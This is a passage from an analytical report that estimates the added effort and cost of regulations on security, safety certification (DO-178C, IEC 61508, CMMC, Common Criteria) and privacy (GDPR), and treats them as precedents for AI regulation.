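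Boehm and Venson meant the Delphi answers to be a starting point, which they planned to correct with data from companies and open-source projects. If project data fixed the multiplier for verification to within 0.5, for instance, the data would get about 22 times the weight of the experts' answers, whose standard deviation was 2.3. Venson, Clark and Boehm (2024) later took up the question in *The effects of required security on software development effort*, published in the Journal of Systems and Software. An estimator who has multipliers fitted to project data should use those instead of the Delphi multipliers.

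### The highest level, worked through

The Delphi experts also estimated how much code security features add. Their median was 10% more at level 1, 25% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 67.5% at level 4. Putting the last figure into COCOMO II with an exponent of 1.1 gives the full cost of the highest level:

1. The extra code multiplies effort by 1.675^1.1, which is about 1.76.
2. The extra practices multiply it by 3.675.
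3. Together they multiply it by 1.76 × 3.675, or about 6.5.

Using the medians, the 100,000-line program that took 466 person-months would take about 3,020, or roughly 6.5 times the baseline effort. Using the means, the size factor is 1.914 and the multiplier is 10.256, which brings the total to about 21 times the baseline. The choice between medians and means is therefore likely to change the estimate more than any decision about the rule itself.

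Few rules would take a developer from nothing to the highest level, so estimates for the steps in between are more useful. As a simplification, the table below assumes that each step raises the practice multiplier by the same ratio, about 1.38. The size figures are the experts' medians.

| Level | Effect of extra code | Effect of extra practices | Effort compared with level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.38 | 1.5 |
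| 2 | 1.28 | 1.92 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 2.65 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 3.68 | 6.5 |

A developer moving from level 2 to level 3 needs about 70% more effort than it already puts in, because the effort multiplier rises from 2.5 to 4.1. A developer at level 0 that brings only a tenth of its software up to level 4 needs roughly 55% more effort overall, because that tenth takes 6.5 times as much effort and the rest takes the same amount as before.

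These results are higher than the other evidence suggests. The survey implies about 25% added effort for all security work on ordinary projects, the 2003 extension gives 25% for moving from nominal to high security, and the weapon-systems model gives 87% for high security. For a demanding but not extreme requirement, a reasonable base rate is 25% to 90% added effort on the software it covers. Figures above 90% come almost entirely from expert opinion about levels of security that few of the experts can have worked at.

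### Savings the multipliers leave out

These multipliers leave out the money developers save later by having fewer flaws to fix, and those savings could be large. A 2002 review of software defects, which Venson cites, found that fixing a severe problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it during the requirements and design phase. For less serious defects, the ratio was only about two.

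Suppose a product costs 100 units to develop and 40 to repair afterwards. A security rule adds 25 units to development and prevents half of the repairs. The developer spends 25 more on development and saves 20 on repairs, so the rule costs it 5 units, a fifth of the estimate based on the effort multiplier alone. These numbers are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on how many repairs the rule prevents.

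Savings like these may explain the lower total cost reported in the 2002 article on a secure commercial system. But one success is weak evidence about typical projects, and companies that end up spending more have less reason to write about it. A developer also keeps only some of the savings. When criminals steal customer records, the customers bear much of the harm. Preventing that harm is a benefit of the rule, but it reduces the developer's compliance cost only if the customers could have made the developer pay for the harm.

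If savings regularly exceeded costs, companies would probably do this work without being told to. The German interviews suggest many do not, perhaps because the costs fall on this year's budget and the savings on a later one. Managers may also be right that for some products the savings are too small to justify the work.

### Fees and delays in Common Criteria evaluation

Effort multipliers cover the developer's own work. Many security rules also require an outside body to check that work, and the Common Criteria is the best-documented example. In the United States, NIAP, a partnership created by the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute, runs the evaluations. Since July 2002, federal policy has required evaluated products in systems that handle classified information or intelligence work.

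GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes the certification process. The vendor writes a document stating what security the product provides, picks one of ten accredited laboratories and negotiates a fee. The laboratory tests the product against that document, and government validators check the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. The fee depends on the laboratory, the assurance level and the number of features the vendor includes. It can be lower if a few small modules handle all the security, because the laboratory then has less to examine.

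In the scheme's early years, laboratories reported fees of $100,000 to $170,000 for an EAL 2 evaluation, which took four to six months, and $300,000 to $750,000 for an EAL 4 evaluation, which took one to two years. The top EAL 4 fee is less than 4% of the development cost of a $20 million product, but more than a third of that of a $2 million product.

The fees are small next to the extra development work that COSECMO predicts. At EAL 4 the model adds 50% to 200% to development effort, which would be $10 million to $40 million for the $20 million product. That is hard to believe for vendors who submitted finished commercial products. Most seem to have done so, since GAO singled out as "proactive" a vendor that had its product evaluated before public release. A vendor that submits an existing product mostly has to write documents and fix flaws, which would not cost more than building the product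 did. COSECMO's figures make more sense for software built from the start to meet the standard.

Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors needed about six months on average to prepare their documentation before testing could start. One laboratory had found documentation flaws in all 90 products it had evaluated. Vendors who kept their documents up to date found later evaluations faster and cheaper, so the cost of a first evaluation overstates the average cost per version over several versions.

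Vendors and laboratories disagreed about how long evaluations took because vendors counted from the day they decided to seek a certificate and laboratories counted from the day they signed the contract. Neither count gives the cost of delay, because a vendor that can sell to everyone else in the meantime loses only its government sales. A Cisco director quoted in Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) said that certification and accreditation should take no more than six months but commonly took 10 to 18, and that some products were obsolete by the time they were approved. Ten of the 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products told GAO that the products on the approved list were not the latest versions.

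A shortage of government staff threatened to make the delays worse. The number of products in evaluation rose from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in February 2006, while the programme lost about ten validators in a single year, and new validators needed one to two years of training. This shortage is a more useful precedent than the fees for an AI law that requires official approval before release, because demand for reviews rose while the number of reviewers fell.

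It is less clear whether all this improved security. NIAP officials told GAO that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average, and officials at six of seven vendors said evaluation had improved their development process. But NIAP had never measured how effective evaluation was, partly because agreements between laboratories and vendors kept the findings secret. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and a long-standing critic, told Route Fifty (*Under attack*, 2007) that evaluation was no worse than any other inspection but "not cost-effective". The United States has since moved away from the higher assurance levels and evaluates most products against a standard list of requirements for their type.

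### The Defense Department's estimate for CMMC

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a newer US rule, requires defence contractors to show that they protect sensitive but unclassified information on their networks. Complying involves both fees and internal work. The Defense Department began adding the rule to contracts in November 2025. It concerns a company's computer systems more than the software it writes, so it is a closer precedent for securing model weights than for testing a model.

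CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, contractors assess themselves against basic safeguards. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and most contractors at that level need a certificate from an outside assessor every three years. Level 3 adds 24 further requirements against the most capable attackers, and government staff do the assessment. The department published these estimates with its draft rule in December 2023:

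| Requirement | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, self-assessment | About $37,000 | About $49,000 |
| Level 2, outside certification | About $105,000 | About $118,000 |
| Level 3, one-time engineering work | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Level 3, recurring engineering work | $490,000 | $4.1 million |

The estimated cost of Level 3 for a small company is at least 25 times that of Level 2, but the two estimates cover different things. The Level 2 figures cover only the assessment and related paperwork. They leave out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because an earlier contract rule had required contractors to meet them since the end of 2017. The department counted the engineering work for Level 3 because those requirements were new for most contractors.

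The department was right, by the usual definition of a baseline, to leave out work that an existing rule already required. But many contractors had never done that work, which was a main reason for creating CMMC. Under the new rule they had to pay for meeting the requirements as well as for the assessment, so the official figure of $105,000 was far too low as a budget for them.

A CMMC certificate covers a company's systems for three years, however many contracts the company wins in that time, so the cost of the outside assessment can be spread across them. For a small contractor with ten contracts, it comes to about $10,500 per contract. A Common Criteria evaluation covers a product, and each new product or major version can need another evaluation.

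Professional cost estimators still have little data on newer security practices. In *Advancing the Art of Cybersecurity Cost Estimating*, MacDougall, Gellatly and Kleinman (2024) found that development and maintenance costs are harder to estimate under both "Zero Trust", where a network checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside, and "Secure by Design", where developers build security in from the start. In the slides for the accompanying talk, MacDougall (2024) called for estimators to collect more cost data. Secure by Design costs are particularly hard to estimate because the better a team builds security into its ordinary work, the harder it is to tell which hours were for security.

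## Added effort from safety certification in aviation and industry

Aircraft makers have worked under a software certification standard since 1982, and makers of industrial control systems have had a similar one since the late 1990s. Under both, developers have to show that software is safe before anyone relies on it. That makes them a natural precedent for the stricter AI rules, although whether anyone could certify an AI model this way is a separate question. Published estimates of the added effort range from 15% to several hundred per cent. They differ partly because they start from different baselines, but some disagreement remains after correcting for that.

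### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C is the main standard for software on commercial aircraft. RTCA, an American non-profit, issued it in late 2011 to replace DO-178B, which dated from 1992. Regulators accept it as one way, though not the only way, to get software approved.

The standard sorts software into five levels, known as DALs, by the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives the failure rate that regulators tolerate for the more serious effects and the number of objectives, meaning results the developer has to demonstrate, that DO-178B set for each level:

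| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerated rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft can't fly on and land safely | 1 in a billion | 66 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor | | 28 |
| E | None | | 0 |

DO-178C raised the number at Level A to 71.

The figure of one in a billion comes from assuming a hundred aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has a hundred possible catastrophic failures and regulators want none of them to happen in that time, each failure can have a chance of only about one in a billion per flight hour.

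Nobody can test software for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. The objectives therefore concern how carefully developers write and check the code, and higher levels mostly require more checking. Rushby points out that few people have asked why more checking should lead to a particular failure rate.

Much of the work goes into four activities. Developers have to link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, which is called traceability. They have to review the requirements, design and code against written standards. They also have to measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the code. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to do much of the checking, which the standard calls independence. Of the 71 objectives at Level A, 43 concern verification.

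The required thoroughness of testing rises with the level, and the strictest grade is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Take an invented rule under which a pilot can use reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and at least one of two sensors shows a wheel turning. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | On the ground? | Left wheel turning? | Right wheel turning? | Reverse thrust |
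|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Blocked |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Blocked |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |

At Level C, the tests have to run every statement in the code, and test 1 alone could do that here. At Level B, they also have to make each decision come out both ways, which tests 1 and 2 do. At Level A, they have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, tests 1 and 3 only in the left wheel, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheel. If a programmer had forgotten the right wheel's sensor, tests 1 and 2 would still pass, but test 4 would fail.

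MC/DC needs only about 11 tests for a decision with ten conditions, out of 1,024 possible combinations, so the number of tests does not explain why engineers find it expensive. Rushby's account suggests that the expense comes from deriving the tests from the requirements but measuring coverage on the code, which means the requirements need to be about as detailed as the code. Developers also have to deal with any code that no test reaches.

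In the United States, engineers who work for the companies but are approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) do much of the official checking. Unlike the European agencies, the FAA charges no fee, but American developers pay for much of their own oversight through these engineers' salaries.

### Safety integrity levels in industry

IEC 61508 is an international standard for the electronics and software that keep equipment safe, such as the protection system in a nuclear power plant. Some industries have their own versions, including ISO 26262 for cars. Benediktsson, Hunter and McGettrick (2001), in *Processes for Software in Safety Critical Systems*, list the failure probabilities that define its four safety integrity levels, or SILs:

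| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for systems that rarely act | Chance of failing per hour, for systems that act constantly |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

For software, each level has a list of "highly recommended" practices. To leave one out, a developer has to give reasons and get an assessor to agree. For example, the SIL 1 list includes coding standards and design reviews. SIL 3 adds fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from an accident to the faults that could cause it, and SIL 4 adds mathematical proof.

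### The conflicting figures

The lowest estimates come from Vance Hilderman, whose company, AFuzion, sells training and advice on DO-178C. In *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* (2014), he wrote that DO-178B had increased costs by 20–40%. *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, his white paper for potential clients, gives 25–40% for DO-178C.

His own figures for the separate levels don't fit the 25–40% range. According to AFuzion's *UAV's*, a paper on drones, Level D takes 15% more effort than Level E, Level C 35% more than D, Level B 10% more than C, and Level A 5% more than B. Multiplied together, these steps put the added effort over Level E at 55% for Level C, 71% for Level B and 79% for Level A. The 25–40% range might describe a product that mixes Level C and Level D parts, but it is much too low for Level A.

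Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, gave far higher estimates in a report called *Certification Cost Estimates for Future Communication Radio Platforms*. The report is no longer on the website of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, but Solcept, a Swiss engineering consultancy, gives its percentages on a web page called *What is the Development Effort?*. By Solcept's reading, Level D takes 2.0 to 2.9 times the effort of uncertified software. Level C adds 54% to that, and Level B adds a further 43%, so Level B takes 4.4 to 6.4 times the effort of uncertified software.

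These numbers are also poorly supported. The report refers to "industry averages" with no known source. Solcept seems to have got the Level D range by adding the report's 75–150% to Hilderman's 25–40%, so the high estimate partly depends on the low one. Multiplying them instead would give a factor of 2.2 to 3.5. There is some support for a high figure. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reported that certification had for the first time cost Rockwell Collins more than developing its products, though that cost includes approval in several countries and isn't limited to software.

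Solcept's own rule of thumb is that safety-critical software takes five times the effort of ordinary development at Levels D and C or SIL 1 and 2, and seven times at Levels B and A or SIL 3 and 4. "Structured" development, with written requirements, reviews and tests but no safety certification, takes three times the effort. Solcept's table comparing these factors with the other published estimates contains a few errors. For instance, it lists the top of the Rockwell Collins range for Level B as 4.6 in one place, although its own inputs give 6.4, and it starts an automotive range at 5 instead of 10.

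The table below uses corrected figures, all of them effort multipliers.

| Estimate | Baseline | Levels D–C or SIL 1–2 | Levels B–A or SIL 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solcept, as published | Ordinary development | 5 | 7 |
| Solcept, divided by 3 | Structured development | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| AFuzion, steps multiplied | Fairly disciplined process | 1.15–1.55 | 1.71–1.79 |
| Rockwell Collins | Fairly disciplined process | 2.0–2.9 (D only) | 4.4–6.4 (B only) |
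| Article on car software | A working product | 1.5–4 | 5 to 10 or more |
| Benediktsson's separate paper | Ordinary product | | 1.7 (SIL 3) |

The last figure comes from Ganssle's (2012) summary, in *The Cost of Quality*, of a paper by Benediktsson on productivity in safety-critical software. Benediktsson estimated it with the COCOMO model rather than measuring it.

The choice of baseline explains much of the gap between Solcept's and AFuzion's estimates. Solcept's figure of seven times the effort of ordinary development is only 2.3 times the effort of structured development, which is not very far from AFuzion's 1.79. A company that already writes down its requirements and tests against them should use the lower multiplier. A company that does neither would have to adopt these practices on top of the certification work, so the rule could multiply its effort by seven.

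Rockwell Collins's figure is much higher than AFuzion's, although both assume that the developer starts at level 2 or 3 on CMMI, a five-level scale for how well an organisation manages its development work. The two companies disagree about how much certification adds. Hilderman has an interest in persuading clients that certification is affordable, and a manufacturer like Rockwell Collins has an interest in persuading regulators that it is expensive.

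### Lines of code per day

Certified projects produce 3 to 12 lines of code per person per day at Level A, 8 to 20 at Level B, 15 to 40 at Level C and 25 to 64 at Level D, according to figures Solcept quotes. These figures seem to come from the same Rockwell Collins report, so they are not an independent check on its percentages. They also disagree with those percentages, which imply that output at Level B is a little under half of output at Level D. Using the geometric midpoint of each range, it is about a third.

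The daily figures also contradict Hilderman, who calls it a myth that the largest jump in software cost comes between Levels B and A. He puts that increase at 5%, but in the daily figures output halves. The number of objectives supports his view, since Level A adds only one to Level B's, while Level C adds 29 to Level D's. But some objectives take far more work than others, and the one added at Level A is MC/DC.

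Both could be partly right, because the daily figures compare different programs. Level A software includes flight controls, which would be difficult to write even without certification, so output per day doesn't show how much of the extra effort is due to the rule. Solcept's numbers have the same problem. Its hours per thousand lines are about four times as high for the upper levels as for the lower ones, while its factors of five and seven differ by only 40%.

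An estimator also can't compare the daily figures with figures for ordinary software from another source. In COCOMO II, the model described in the previous section, a typical program of 100,000 lines takes 466 person-months, or about 11 lines per person per day. Level D software would then be at least twice as fast to write as ordinary software, so the two sources must cover different parts of the work.

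### A Level A project with recorded hours

One Level A project is much better documented. Between June 2013 and December 2017, a Brazilian company with about 200 software engineers developed flight control software for an aircraft. It recorded 270,560 hours of work, or 1,780 person-months, for about 170,000 lines of code. That is about five lines per person per day, within the Level A range. At $50 an hour, the work would cost about $80 a line, within the $25 to $100 that Coverity, a vendor of code-checking tools, has given for DO-178 certification.

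At the start, the company had used COCOMO II to estimate the effort at 1,257 person-months, and the project took about 42% more. About 58% of the overrun came from underestimating the size of the program, which the engineers had expected to be 140,000 lines. With the true size, the same formula gives about 1,560 person-months, and the actual effort was only 14% higher than that. The schedule forecast was much further off, at 30.6 months when the project actually took 54.

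The project also allows a rough estimate of the effort that certification added. The engineers had rated the required reliability and documentation "very high". COCOMO II multiplies effort by 1.26 for that reliability rating and 1.23 for that documentation rating, or 1.55 together. If certification also caused all of the unexplained 14%, the multiplier would be about 1.77. This suggests that Level A certification added 55–77% to the effort of a company that rated its own processes as very mature. The estimate still depends partly on the model, because nobody wrote the same software without certification.

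Most of the other figures are harder to trace. AFuzion and Solcept are consultancies, Coverity sells tools, and the Rockwell Collins report is known mainly from quotations. The agreement around 1.7 and 1.8 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the Benediktsson figure and the Brazilian calculation both depend on COCOMO, and Solcept uses Hilderman's estimates as two of its sources.

For a developer with a disciplined process, a reasonable starting estimate is 15–70% added effort at the lower levels and 70–130% at the higher ones. The Rockwell Collins and automotive figures are too poorly documented to determine the middle of the range, but they are a good reason to allow for much larger increases on some projects.

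These percentages apply only to the part of the product that has a safety function. Solcept advises developers to isolate that part so that they don't have to certify the whole product. Its factors are too low for products with only a small safety function, because the documents and procedures take nearly as much work for a small function as for a large one.

Developers can also avoid a rule by moving work outside its scope. According to Hilderman, some avionics companies moved functions from software into hardware because DO-178B did not cover hardware. The industry then needed a second standard, DO-254, for hardware. A cost estimate that assumes the same functions stay within a rule's scope will miss the cost of such redesigns, which do not necessarily make anything safer.

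### What practitioners said about cost

In the late 1990s the FAA had received many complaints that software certification cost too much and took too long. It sponsored an independent team to survey the people who did the work. Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues (1999), in *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*, report answers from about 300 developers, managers and certification specialists at American companies. The survey asked about particular activities under DO-178B, how costly each one was, and how much of it the respondent's company would do if the standard did not require it:

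| Activity | Cost "substantial" or worse | Would do as much, or almost as much, without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| MC/DC | 75% | 24% |
| Traceability | 55% | 66% |
| Independent checking | 48% | 59% |
| Qualifying software tools | 40% | Under 37% |
| Quality assurance | 32% | 73% |

The last column gives direct evidence of what companies would do without the rule. Most respondents found traceability expensive, but two-thirds said their companies would do about as much of it anyway, so the rule causes only part of that expense. MC/DC is also expensive, and companies do most of it only because of the rule. An estimate based on total cost alone would therefore greatly overstate the burden of traceability.

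Respondents may have exaggerated how conscientious their companies would be without a rule. The researchers recruited participants through companies because no list of eligible people existed from which to draw a random sample. Respondents answered in words such as "substantial", which can't be converted into percentages of effort.

Respondents who had worked on Level A software disagreed about the value of MC/DC. About 71% said it rarely or never found errors, but 21 people said it had found safety-critical ones. Nearly half thought it somewhat or extremely valuable. Several reported that its costs fell once they had tools for it.

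More than half of respondents had been made to update documents at or near the end of a project when the changes had no effect on safety or maintenance. In 61% of those cases, the updates delayed approval. About 40% said they produced some data only for certification and never used it in development. Even so, two-thirds did not think the standard's documentation requirements were excessive, and the researchers found that many complaints came from misunderstanding what the standard required.

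### Process maturity and the first project

Several researchers argue that a well-run developer can produce safe software without spending much more. Wong, Demel and colleagues (2011) argue in *Safe Software*, a review of five safety standards and several projects, that mature processes and suitable tools can keep the cost down. According to Ganssle's summary of Benediktsson's paper on productivity, SIL 3 software takes 1.7 times the effort of an ordinary product, but a developer at level 4 of the maturity scale needs no more effort for SIL 3 software than a level 1 developer needs for an ordinary product.

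This comparison understates the effort that certification adds, because it changes both the developer's maturity and the safety requirement. A mature developer would also write ordinary software with less effort, so the right baseline is what that same developer would have spent without the safety requirement. Against that baseline, SIL 3 still takes 1.7 times the effort. Maturity reduces the person-months needed, but not necessarily the percentage that certification adds.

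The claim that process maturity fully offsets the added effort of SIL 3 also looks optimistic. Benediktsson and colleagues give COCOMO II figures in which moving from the bottom of the maturity scale to level 4 reduces effort on a 100,000-line program by about 25%. Multiplying the 1.7 for SIL 3 by 0.75 gives about 1.27, so the mature developer's SIL 3 program would still take about 27% more effort than the immature developer's ordinary one. The percentage reduction grows with program size, but it would not offset the added effort of SIL 3 until a program reached somewhere between one and ten million lines.

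COCOMO II and Solcept give opposite estimates of how disciplined development affects effort. In Solcept's factors, going from ordinary to structured development triples the effort. In COCOMO II, raising process maturity from the lowest level to level 3 reduces effort by about 20% for a project of 100,000 lines. COCOMO II has the better evidence, because its coefficients come from data on real projects, while Solcept's factor closely follows an estimate by Hilderman. Some of the difference may come from what each counts, since a quick product with few documents takes little effort until someone has to maintain it. If COCOMO II is right, the multiplier of seven is far too high even for a company that starts with poor processes.

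Many developers would need to improve their processes before they could meet the higher safety levels. Benediktsson and colleagues argue that SIL 3 needs a process at level 3 of a similar scale and SIL 4 a process at level 4. They compared these requirements with assessments of real projects from trials of the scale. On the most safety-critical projects, 42% of the assessed processes were at least two levels short. The companies had volunteered for the trials, so the figure may not represent the industry. If a rule forces a company to make these improvements, the estimate should include their cost.

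Costs also tend to fall after the first certified project. In the NASA survey, respondents with more DO-178B experience attributed less cost to independent checking. Companies that had been through many approvals also attributed less cost to quality assurance, perhaps because they could spread the same staff and procedures over more projects. Laboratories reported the same pattern for Common Criteria evaluations. Starting late, however, raises costs. Solcept warns that making existing software meet a safety standard can take almost as much effort as writing it, because developers usually have to restructure the code to meet the requirements.

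Estimates of a new rule's cost should therefore be higher for the first product than for later ones. Most of these sources average experienced companies into the base rate, which will understate the cost in the first year.

### Savings from modelling and formal verification

In *Testing or Formal Verification*, Moy and Ledinot (2013), writing with colleagues from Airbus, a research laboratory and a tool company, say that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development work. That upper figure is hard to reconcile with Hilderman's 79% increase for Level A. A project that spends seven units on verification for every unit of other work spends eight in total. For that to be only 79% more than the project would have spent without certification, it would have needed about three and a half units of verification anyway, which seems implausible. Certification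 probably added more to the cost of such projects than Hilderman's figures suggest.

Formal verification replaces some tests with mathematical proof. Airbus has used it this way on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. An engineer specifies what each small piece of code should do, and a tool tries to prove that the code does it for every possible input. Moy and Ledinot report that this takes Airbus less effort overall than testing, mainly because engineers can rerun a proof after changing the code instead of rewriting tests. At Dassault-Aviation, a maker of business jets, proof strengthened a check that engineers had previously done by hand, so there was no earlier testing effort to compare it with.

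The FAA later commissioned a study of ways to make certification cheaper. In *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations*, Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues (2016) call the cost of complying with DO-178B "generally high", but they found no other standard that could replace it. They also looked at Rockwell Collins, where engineers built a formal model of the software's requirements and a separate model of its design, then checked one against the other. The engineers found nearly all the faults before testing began, so testing went smoothly and the company saved time and money. When customers changed the requirements late in the project, the engineers could update the models and repeat the check instead of rewriting possibly thousands of tests.

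The study's summary calls these savings "significant" but gives no percentage, so an estimator can't subtract them from a base rate. The companies that achieved them also had unusual expertise. Heimdahl and colleagues add that a proof can mislead if it depends on a wrong assumption. They also suspect that engineers notice other faults while checking software by hand, and that tools might miss these. Nobody knows how many faults that would let through, so some of the apparent saving may come from doing less checking.

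## Costs of privacy regulation

Most of the evidence on security rules and safety certification comes from asking developers what the work cost, or from models built partly on their answers. Researchers could almost never observe what the same product would have cost without the rule, because companies do not build it both ways. Privacy law gives economists something closer to an experiment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became enforceable against more than 20 million firms at once, on 25 May 2018, while many similar firms elsewhere were not covered.

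The GDPR gives people rights over their personal data, such as the right to see it or have a company delete it. Companies that handle personal data must protect it, keep records of how they use it, and report most breaches to a regulator within 72 hours. They must also assess the risks before starting a high-risk use, and some must appoint a data protection officer. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The EU already had a data protection law from 1995, so the GDPR's cost is only what it added to the cost of complying with that law.

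Economists usually estimate the law's effect by difference-in-differences. They measure how much an outcome changed among firms subject to the law and subtract how much it changed over the same period among firms that were not. The difference is the law's effect if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

That condition can fail if something else affected European firms in 2018. Researchers look for this by checking whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. The GDPR may also have applied to the comparison firms, since it covers companies anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU. In that case the method understates the effect.

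### Storage and computing after the GDPR

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) uses records from a large cloud provider, a company that rents out storage and computing over the internet. The records cover about 37,000 firms from 2015 to 2021 and give the amount of data each firm stored and the hours of computing it bought each month.

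The researchers could not see where a firm's customers lived, so they treated firms that used only European data centres as subject to the law and firms that used only American ones as not subject to it. They left out firms that used both. They compared firms in the same industry that had used similar amounts of storage or computing before the law. The main comparison stops in March 2020, before the pandemic could distort it and soon after California's privacy law took effect.

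Storage in the two groups moved together until the GDPR took effect, and then a gap opened gradually. European firms stored about 13% less than comparable American firms in the first year and 26% less in the second, when they also did 15% less computing. (These are differences in logarithms. The exact gaps in the second year are about 23% and 14%.)

European firms may not have deleted any data. For example, if American firms' storage had grown from 100 units to 155 and European firms' from 100 to 120, European firms would be storing 23% less than American firms but still more than before.

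Data moved elsewhere probably explains little of the gap. The records come from one provider, so they don't show whether firms moved data to a competitor or back to their own machines. But Demirer and colleagues found similar results for firms that used no other cloud provider, and for start-ups, which rarely have their own machines.

To convert the fall in storage into a cost, the researchers calculated how much more expensive data would have had to become for cost-minimising firms to change their mix of storage and computing as the European firms did. They estimated that a firm uses only about 3–4% less data per hour of computing when data become 10% more expensive relative to computing. Because firms can't easily replace one with the other, even a modest change in the mix implies a large rise in the cost of data.

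By this method, the GDPR raised the cost of data by 22.4% on average, and by 28.1% for software firms. The increase includes the cost of better security, answering people's requests and the risk of fines. It excludes fixed costs that don't depend on how much data a firm holds, such as the salary of a data protection officer.

This figure is less certain than the fall in storage. About 15% of the estimates for individual firms were negative, which the researchers attributed mainly to noise. In their December 2024 version, Demirer and colleagues estimated an average increase of 20%, and 24% for software firms. The measured falls in storage and computing were the same in both versions, so the difference in the estimated increases came from the model.

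### Why a 22% increase raises total costs by less than 1%

Firms combine data with computing to produce what Demirer and colleagues call "information". Data make up 23% of its cost and computing the other 77%, so a 22.4% rise in the cost of data should raise the cost of information by about 5%. Because firms differ, the researchers also did the calculation firm by firm and found an average increase of 4.2%. Firms offset 0.3 points of that by using a little more computing in place of data, leaving an increase of 3.9%.

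Information is in turn a small part of what a company spends, so the increase shrinks again:

| | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Rise in the cost of information | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Information as a share of spending | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Rise in total production cost | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

The last row is roughly the second row multiplied by the third. A software firm's data became 28% more expensive, but its total costs rose by about 0.6%. The share of total spending in the cost formula scales down cost increases in the same way, which will matter for AI developers because they spend heavily on computing.

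The multiplication works for moderate price increases that a firm can pay, but not if a law makes an input unobtainable. Electricity is a small share of most companies' costs, but a company with no electricity would lose far more than that share.

The software estimate could plausibly lie between 0.29% and 1.57%, mainly because sources give different figures for how much firms spend on information. Demirer and colleagues put the total across the three industries at €18.1 billion a year. This total is rougher than the percentages because they calculated it by multiplying each percentage by the industry's contribution to GDP, which is not the same as its costs.

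### Spending and profits

Companies report much higher GDPR costs in surveys. In the surveys Demirer and colleagues collected, spending ranged from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest companies. Between a fifth and a half of the money went on staff, and most of the rest went on technology, consultants, lawyers and training.

For a hypothetical software firm with yearly costs of $20 million, a 0.62% rise would be $124,000, while $1.7 million would be 8.5% of its costs. Much of the difference is probably fixed and one-off spending that the cloud study leaves out, such as appointing a data protection officer, mapping the company's data and rewriting its privacy notices. Companies may also count work they were already doing under the 1995 law. Companies with a privacy department spend more and are probably more likely to answer such a survey. Ernst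 & Young, an accounting firm, estimated that the world's 500 largest corporations were on track to spend $7.8 billion in 2018. That is about $16 million each, far below $70 million.

Profits are a useful check on both kinds of estimate because they reflect fixed and variable costs, and companies must report them to tax authorities and shareholders whatever they think of the law. *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance* (Koski and Valmari, 2020) compared European and American companies from 2014 to 2018. The profit margins of data-intensive European firms grew by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than those of their American counterparts.

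Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, found a much smaller effect. They compared about 277,000 patent-holding companies outside the EU according to how much their industries sold to European consumers. Among technology firms, greater exposure to Europe was associated with 2.1% lower profits after the law took effect. Sales did not change, which suggests that the firms kept their customers but had higher costs.

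One result is in points of profit margin and the other is a percentage of profits. For a firm with a 10% profit margin, losing 1.7 to 3.4 points means losing 17–34% of its profits, roughly ten times the 2.1% in the other study. Some of this gap arises because Frey and Presidente's technology firms sold, on average, only a small part of their output to European consumers, so the law affected little of their business. Koski and Valmari's European firms were fully subject to the law, but a comparison of whole economies can also reflect other differences between Europe and the United States that year.

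Both figures are uncertain. In an earlier draft, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), Frey and Presidente put the fall in profits at 8% and the fall in sales at 2%. They also do not necessarily interpret the link as causal, because exposure to European consumers may be correlated with something they could not observe.

Their results suggest that much of the cost was one-time. Expenses outside a company's normal operations rose by about a fifth, while ordinary operating expenses did not rise measurably. Profits started to fall in 2017, as firms prepared, and by 2019 the effect on profits was no longer statistically significant. But the researchers had only about half as many observations for 2019 as for earlier years, which makes a continuing effect harder to detect. In a survey that Demirer and colleagues cite, firms expected to pay compliance costs repeatedly.

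### Activity given up

Privacy rules can lead a company to cut back an existing activity or drop a product it would otherwise have made, as well as spend money on compliance. Surveys of compliance budgets measure only the spending. A company that gives up an activity may even report lower compliance spending.

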